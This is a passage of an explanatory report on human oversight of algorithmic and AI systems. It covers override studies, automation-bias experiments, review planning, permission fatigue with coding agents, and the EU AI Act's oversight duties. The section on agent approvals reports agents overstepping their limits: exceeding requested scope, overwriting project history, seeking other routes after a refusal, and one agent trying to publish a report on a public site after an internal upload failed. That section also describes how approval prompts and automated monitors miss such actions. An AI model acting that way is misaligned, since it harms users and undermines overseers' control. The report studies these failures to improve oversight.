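| Part of the second experiment | Those predicted to do poorly | Profit rose, but this could be due to chance |
| Part of the second experiment | Those predicted to do well | Profit fell |

The first experiment included only price changes that already looked bad, so its results alone might have persuaded the company to stop managers from changing prices. Across the whole range of changes, the managers' good and bad ones roughly cancelled out. Managers could only lower prices, which helps explain why revenue fell when the researchers blocked their changes. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which gave them access to unusually detailed data but also an interest in the outcome.

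Sorting good overrides from bad can be worth more than banning them all. Suppose a manager overrides 100 prices. Forty of the changes draw on real knowledge and gain €50 each, while the other 60 come from habit and lose €40 each.

| Policy | Good changes kept | Bad changes kept | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 40 | 60 | −€400 |
| Block all | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| Block those predicted to do poorly | 32 | 15 | +€1,000 |

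The filter in the last row blocks eight good changes and lets through a quarter of the bad ones, but the company still does better with it than under either simple rule. However, a filter that uses the algorithm's own predictions may block a change by a manager who has noticed a trend those predictions don't reflect.

Staff may also depart from a system's instructions because they are hard to carry out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers at warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba. An algorithm specified which box to use and how to pack it, and workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had a better solution, perhaps because they could see that a soft item would fold. In other cases they took a larger box because the instruction was too fiddly to follow.

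The researchers predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the algorithm's instructions for those packages, rather than ordering workers to comply. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The workers' overrides contained useful information about the algorithm, even when their own choices were not the most efficient.

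Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether someone should investigate. A tool uses public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time, a technical fault made it show wrong scores for some cases without the workers knowing.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what those scores should have been. The workers had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they had not been ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had probably noticed that the score did not fit the caller's account or the records.

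This is rare evidence of discernment in real work, because the fault created unplanned errors. It does not show that the workers' decisions were right, because the researchers only compared the displayed score with the corrected one, and even a correctly calculated score can misjudge the danger to a child. The workers also missed some errors.

The results may differ because the value of an override depends on what information the person has. The child-welfare workers heard the call, which the score did not include. The hiring managers had an interview, but it seems to have added more bias or error than useful information. Before deciding how freely staff may override a system, an organisation can ask them to record a reason for each override and then compare results by reason. A bank, for example, can later check a reason such as "the applicant has a signed job offer", but not "I had a good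 feeling about them".

### Field studies of generative AI

Overrides are harder to count with generative AI because people can edit its suggestions, but researchers could measure how often staff in a customer-support centre followed suggested replies. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an assistant built on an early OpenAI model. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

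Agents who at first followed more of the suggestions also had larger gains, but this does not prove that following every suggestion would help. Some agents may have followed more because they received better suggestions, or because they had more to learn. The best agents may have been right to ignore many suggestions, since the system had learned partly from the conversations of people like them.

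Consultants trusted generative AI too much in another experiment, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In 2023 they gave realistic work tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. The AI made the consultants faster and improved their work on tasks it could do well. But the researchers had also deliberately chosen a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and on that problem consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but they have other limits, which users may be just as slow to notice.

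A larger study in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), followed 39,849 patient visits during ordinary care at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that read their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a possible serious problem. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant.

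When the assistant was first installed, clinicians at Penda left many of its red warnings unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues show others how to use the assistant, told clinicians how often they were acting on its warnings, and rewarded good use. Clinicians began to resolve more warnings, and over time they also triggered fewer, which suggests that they were learning what the assistant checked for.

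OpenAI, which made the assistant's underlying model, took part in the research. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they felt better, perhaps because many would have recovered anyway.

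## Arranging work so that people check the right outputs

The coloured signals at Penda's clinics showed clinicians which visits needed a second look. Most organisations that use AI also have to choose which outputs to check, because the systems produce more than staff have time to review.

### What a team can check in a day

Suppose a bank team receives 400 AI-written application summaries a day, and 20 of them are wrong. Each summary takes three minutes to check, so checking them all would take 20 hours. If the team has six hours, it can check 120 summaries at random, which will include about six of the wrong ones. If a warning signal picks out 100 summaries that include 15 of the wrong ones, the team can check those in five hours.

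Reviewers don't notice every error they look at, so the last two columns assume that they catch 70%.

| Plan | Hours | Errors in the checked summaries | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 400 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Check 120 at random | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Check the 100 flagged | 5 | 15 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

Checking only the flagged summaries catches three-quarters as many errors as checking everything, in a quarter of the time. Reviewers may also catch a larger share of the errors in what they check, since people are better at finding things that are more common.

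More checking can make results worse, because reviewers sometimes "correct" a summary that was right. If they do this to 5% of the correct summaries they check, checking all 400 removes 14 errors but adds 19. Checking only the flagged ones removes 10 or 11 and adds about four.

The signal misses five errors among the 300 summaries it leaves unflagged. The team could spend its sixth hour checking 20 of these, chosen at random. The sample would contain an error only about one day in three, but over several months the results would show whether the signal had started to miss more errors.

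Organisations can also try to change how people treat the outputs they look at, but this often fails. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no explicit effect.

### Deciding first and slowing down

People who see an answer before they have thought about a case may not think about it much afterwards. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" methods to prevent this. People had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

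The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
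|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but on questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. The three versions worked about equally well. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed, however. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so by a rough calculation, accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. This suggests that people also rejected more of the correct advice.

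Participants rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex than those without it (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Cognitive forcing mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, yet these people trusted and liked it less than advice shown immediately. A company that chose a design by asking them which they preferred might reject the one that helped them most.

The time required depends on the version. A 30-second wait on all 400 summaries would take 3 hours 20 minutes, more than half of the team's six hours. On the 100 flagged summaries it would take 50 minutes, which just fits. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the delay selectively, where it is likely to improve the decision. Deciding first takes longer because the officer has to do the task without help. For a summary, that means reading the whole application, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

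### Second opinions

Another person's view might alert an officer to a mistake in the AI's recommendation. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the answers of an AI that was right about 15 of the reviews. Most participants also saw the answer of another person, who had judged the review without AI.

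People who saw a second opinion from another person accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, by 0.14 to 0.22. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly. When the other person disagreed with the AI, participants were less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Second opinions can make people less likely to accept correct AI advice as well as wrong advice, so whether they reduce errors overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. For example, suppose they cut acceptance of wrong advice by 12 percentage points and acceptance of correct advice by four. Over 100 cases, an AI that is right 75% of the time gives 25 wrong answers and 75 right ones, so the team avoids three errors and makes three new ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the team avoids 0.6 errors and makes 3.8 new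 ones.

Better second opinions might have helped more. In one group, the people giving second opinions agreed with the AI only 30% of the time, so they could have been right on at most 55% of the reviews. But participants did no better overall when the second opinions came from people who agreed with the AI 77% of the time.

In another experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues described the same second opinions as coming from either a person or another AI system. The label made no significant difference. People in two of the four groups that received second opinions were less accurate than people who received none.

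People also took longer to decide when the second opinion often contradicted the AI, and at work someone has to spend time producing it. Letting people choose when to get a second opinion may work better. Lu and colleagues found that this could sometimes reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance. But people have to recognise when they need help, and overconfident employees may not.

### Warnings on selected outputs

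Unlike a general delay or a routine second opinion, a warning appears on only some outputs. If those outputs are mostly wrong, it can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones rather than just making them more cautious.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related rule in a second experiment with visual puzzles. Twenty people saw an AI's answer and the probability it gave each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough above the next highest, and had left the person to decide only the remaining puzzles.

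| | Accepted correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every puzzle | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Person decides only when the AI is unsure | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The rule lost a few of the people's corrections but prevented many more mistaken rejections. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so nobody used the rule, and the sample was small, at 20 people. The rule would also fail if the AI was confidently wrong.

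*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested warnings on physicians. In their earlier trial, wrong advice had lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians by 14 points. In the new trial, 72 AI-trained physicians each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

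All the physicians therefore received bad advice in half the cases, but only the treatment group saw the "nudge", which had two parts. When these physicians opened the panel containing the recommendation, they first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Below this, they saw a rating of that specific recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the confidence of three language models from different families.

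The trial's registration describes how the colours worked:

| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, for example, a recommendation rated 80% would be red and one rated 95% would be orange. Orange was meant to keep physicians alert even when the advice was probably right. Even green recommendations came with a standard caution.

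Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average. The 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

Because every physician in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic lights, the trial cannot show which one helped. The figure might have made physicians more careful with all the advice, or the traffic lights might have directed their attention to the bad advice. To find out, the researchers would have needed groups that saw only one of the two, and ideally a group that saw random traffic lights.

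The nudge also gave physicians new information, since the rating was in effect a second opinion from three other models. Some of the gain may come from that information rather than from more careful thinking.

The average across six cases also doesn't show whether the nudge led physicians to reject good advice. If scores on the three cases with correct advice stayed the same, scores on the other three must have risen by about 15 points. But the average would be the same if the nudge lowered scores where the advice was correct by five points and raised the others by about 20. Such a drop would matter more in a clinic, where good advice would be far more common than in the trial.

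Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. Models trained on similar material to ChatGPT may make the same mistakes and rate them highly, but there is no particular reason for three independent models to share a mistake that a researcher inserted. A hospital could test this by running the rating on past cases where the AI was wrong.

The extra ratings take computing time, but they burden staff only if the warnings slow them down or are often false. In the bank's example, 85 of the 100 flagged summaries are correct. Officers who take a flag to mean that a summary is wrong will soon decide that the flags are useless, so the bank should explain that a flag means an error is more likely than usual, about 15% rather than 5%. It should also avoid describing unflagged summaries as safe.

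### Training

Training could teach people that AI makes mistakes, how to evaluate its output, or where a particular system tends to fail. Lu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training reduced inappropriate reliance, but add that general lessons about AI have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

The physicians in the nudge trial had all completed at least ten hours of training on language models, including practice in evaluating their output, but the nudge still raised their scores. Neither this trial nor the earlier one had an untrained group, so the benefit of the training is unknown.

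Training can also make people accept fewer correct outputs. The tutorial in the 2023 experiment with logic questions may have had this effect on people who underrated themselves.

The time needed for training is easy to underestimate. Giving ten reviewers 20 hours of training each takes 200 hours, as much time as the bank team would need to check its flagged summaries for 40 days. A shorter session on the system's known weak points may be a better use of time. If the system often misreads the income of self-employed applicants, reviewers can learn to check for that from a few examples.

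Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that organisations put nearly the whole burden of oversight on users. People are told in guidelines and on-screen messages to "double-check" outputs, but the software gives them hardly any means of doing it well. Mitchell et al. want developers and employers to support checkers' judgement and counteract the loss of skill that comes with long use of automation. A bank, for example, could have officers regularly assess some applications without AI, which takes time but keeps them in practice.

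### Planted test errors

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding a few outputs it knows are wrong to the ones they check. It records which of these they catch and removes the rest before anyone acts on them. Without such a test, the organisation would not know whether its reviewers catch 70% of errors or 20%, because it would have no record of the errors they missed.

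Measuring a reviewer's catch rate reliably takes many cases, as does measuring an officer's accuracy. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run could catch anywhere from 61 to 79 of 100 planted errors, and checking those 100 takes five hours. Measuring a whole team over several months is therefore more practical than ranking individuals.

The test should also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, and the bank would mistake this for excellent checking. Adding some correct summaries that carry warning flags would show how often reviewers reject good work.

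There is little evidence that planted errors make people more careful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people seemed more careful immediately after a visible failure, but the effect did not last. Frequent planted errors might keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, or they might teach reviewers to expect tricks and reject good outputs. Staff may also resent a test they discover by accident. Telling them that tests happen, but not when, avoids the deception and should not spoil the measurement.

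The largest recent test of this kind involved AI agents, and its results were poor.

### How approval becomes a habit

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask the user for permission before a step. The user can approve or refuse, and many tools also let the user allow that kind of action without being asked again.

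Most of these requests are harmless, so users can start to approve them automatically, as hospital staff do when they dismiss alarms. If one request in 100 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a user reads for almost 17 minutes, on average, to come across one dangerous request.

Reading a request may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents affected users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the code in the file will do. These are all reports of problems, so they don't show how often approval works.

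Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The high approval rate could simply mean that 97% of the requests are safe. Plans are also fewer and easier to understand than commands, and people may reject one just to ask for changes.

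To find out whether users notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and people probably take more care with their own files. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall during a session, because people who approve everything quickly also get through more requests. Even so, the safeguard stopped only one danger in seven, which is weak protection.

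Anthropic's automated check, "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and would have allowed only six that they had stopped. Using both would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison to justify changing its default setting, but the gap between the testers and the automated check is too large for small flaws in the study to explain.

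### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps, according to usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* and jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarise the data.

| Claude Code users | New | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
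| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

In the figure on approval, experienced users are those who had completed about 750 sessions or more. The pattern suggests that they move from approving steps in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often because those who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop it by refusing one, so more interruptions don't prove that they watch more closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic describes the shift as a gradual build-up of trust, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but accepts that part of it may be users changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

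Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could then treat a tired user's clicks as a considered preference.

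Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking about seven kinds of action, including reading secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services.

| Developers | Often approve at least one kind of action without close review |
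|---|---|
| All | 64% |
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Review code less carefully | 67% |

The difference between careful and less careful code reviewers could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more of the agents' work without close review, so the agents with the most freedom may get the least review.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This suggests that training consisting mainly of warnings may not make people review more carefully, though it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness.

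Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without careful review. These findings are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. While 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

### Approving fewer steps

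Suppose a bank's AI agent takes 200 steps to handle ten loan applications. It reads documents, writes summaries and sends ten letters to customers. An officer who approves every step, at ten seconds each, spends about 33 minutes. An officer who approves only the letters, at three minutes each, spends 30 minutes and can read each letter properly before it reaches a customer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar way of sorting an AI agent's actions. Reading and searching files needs no approval. Editing files within the project doesn't either, because the user can review and undo the edits. A second AI model checks the remaining actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. The user has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

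In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, this check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important systems. When it made auto mode the default for most plans in August 2026, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

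People don't necessarily decide better when they are asked about fewer actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

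| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI allows some actions and refers the rest | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

In the second arrangement, the AI referred all seven unrequested actions to the person. People had far fewer harmless requests to review, but better filtering alone did not make them more discerning. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% when they saw everything.

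Rules did worst. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan concludes that people don't commit to rules that would protect them because they like to keep their options open.

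The experiment tests judgement better than it tests fatigue, because 18 requests in two minutes are too few to tire anyone. Participants had nothing real at stake. Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, 88% of the group asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the group with rules, so the comparison with that group was not fully randomised.

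An organisation can avoid many approvals by reviewing results instead of steps, which suits actions that can be undone. An officer who finds a wrong figure in a draft summary can correct it, but by the time anyone reviews a refusal letter that has already gone out, the customer may have given up on a house. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable, so that people know which requests deserve their time.

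A reviewer who approves steps one at a time can also miss a problem with the task as a whole. According to the same study, an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than anyone asked, and it may look for another route when a user refuses. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this, but a user who had been approving upload commands all morning might not have noticed that the destination had changed. A reviewer who has agreed a plan at the start can compare such steps with it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

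Some of an agent's actions leave no trace in its output. An agent preparing a loan summary might open the customer's medical records and still produce a good summary. Nobody would discover that access by reading the summary, so the bank has to block it beforehand or log what the agent opens. Only 20% of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

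## Human oversight as a safeguard

A log of everything an AI agent has opened protects customers only if somebody reads it and can act on it. Many governments now require organisations to assign people to this kind of work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing a reviewer is not enough.

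### Three forms of oversight

A bank can oversee its lending model in three ways, and it may use all of them at once.

| Form | At the bank | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | A loan officer accepts or overrides every recommendation | A payslip that doesn't match the application | The officer sees one case at a time |
| A person monitors and can intervene | The system grants small loans by itself, and a supervisor can stop it | A sudden jump in refusals | Attention fades when little goes wrong |
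| An institution audits the whole | A separate team studies thousands of decisions and can change or withdraw the system | Unequal treatment of similar applicants | Some of the harm has already happened |

Suppose a lending model refuses 6% of women and 4% of men with similar finances. A loan officer who handles ten applications a day would not notice the difference. An audit team would need nearly 2,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this gap from chance. But the audit team never meets the applicants, so it would not learn, as the loan officer might, that one of them had a signed job offer.

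People in different roles can also pass information to one another. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects an AI system's report on one patient and tells the hospital that the system keeps making the same mistake. The hospital can then stop using the system for certain patients.

People are bad at staying alert when a system rarely fails, so monitoring is harder than it may look. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show. US investigators found that the distraction had prevented the driver from reacting in time, but also that Uber's system had not done enough to keep the driver attentive.

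The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check the machine's work.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets human oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. It divides the work between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

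*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, decline to use the system, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

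Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware that people may follow the system's output automatically or rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. It also argues that a duty to make people aware may be hard to enforce. For example, a provider might meet the duty with a warning in the manual, while the deployer gives each reviewer 300 cases a day.

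The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

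Neither article says what share of errors a reviewer must catch, or how long a reviewer should have for each case.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

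### Can people do what the policies assume?

Four years before the amendment, the policy researcher Ben Green argued that rules like these rest on an untested assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found three approaches.

| What the policy relies on | Documents | Green's objection |
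|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An organisation can escape the limits by having someone approve every output |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People often override the wrong outputs |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and the usual ingredients, such as explanations, have a poor record |

Green cites evidence from policing and the courts. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

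Some of these policies also contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the reoffending score described earlier, if they exercised their own discretion. It upheld a man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, but if it does, all the court's original worries about error and bias apply.

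Green's second objection is that a promise of human review makes people more willing to accept a bad system. Green thinks officials who trust an algorithm only because someone will correct it should improve it or stop using it. Detroit's police chief said the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose it produced 100 matches and a very good reviewer rejected 90% of the wrong ones while keeping all four correct ones. About ten wrong matches would still get through, so roughly 70% of the approved matches would be wrong.

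### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced disciplinary action.

Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully. But the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use a poorly tested system, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents. Green argues that oversight policies make it easy for leaders to take credit when an algorithm works and blame its operators when it doesn't.

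The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but this operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. The EDPS paper recommends that after a failure, organisations ask why the system gave the operator too many alerts or too little guidance, not just why the operator missed the problem.

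Reviewers can still be held responsible for their decisions, but how responsible they are depends partly on the working conditions the bank sets. A loan officer who had ten minutes, the bank statement and the power to refuse a loan bears more responsibility than one who had 20 seconds and a score.

### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a public agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first have to show that no ethical objection rules the algorithm out. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous, open tests have shown it to be accurate and fair.

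| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm would have to test them together, first in experiments with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish the results, and elected representatives or the public would have to approve the plan. Green's model is a 2018 rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A private bank's board or regulator could demand the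 same evidence.

One reply to Green is that human reviewers do catch errors. Green acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong, which suggests that human review is sometimes useful.

The Allegheny workers learned things from callers that the score left out. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it lacks that advantage, so the Allegheny case does not show that a law can assume human review works. Green's proposal would allow a role for people like the Allegheny workers, provided the agency had evidence that they improved decisions.

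That evidence may be hard to get in advance. Researchers learned how the Allegheny workers dealt with wrong scores only because the tool malfunctioned in real use, and an experiment with written cases might have left out what the workers learned from the calls. By default, Green would also leave decisions with people until the tests are done, which is cautious if those people decide well but prolongs the harm if they are more biased or less accurate than the algorithm. And much of Green's evidence comes from experiments with older systems, so it doesn't establish how well people oversee current ones.

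### An experiment on hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human decision-makers would prevent an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They measured how well the applicants worked by having them add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They measured how well the applicants repaid loans by lending each of them 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and letting them decide how much to return.

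The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them a fair AI, 477 a generic AI and 460 no AI. They told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and those with the fair AI that relying on it would not. They paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or repaid.

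They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Favoured women | Favoured neither | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | Favoured Germans |

The fair AI removed a bias against men, while the generic AI replaced it with a bias against women. The professionals' own preferences also mattered, and to the same degree whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. In their stated preferences, Germans tended to favour German applicants and Italians favoured Italian ones.

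The professionals followed both systems equally often, but they did not simply obey them. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that people showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the generic AI still influenced them enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

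The experiment tested a weak form of oversight. The professionals were warned about the generic AI, but their pay depended on the applicants' performance, not on fairness. The generic models were also more accurate (about 91% to 92%, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones), though the researchers did not check these figures on fresh data. A reviewer whose job was to prevent discrimination might have behaved differently, but many real reviewers also work for employers who reward results.

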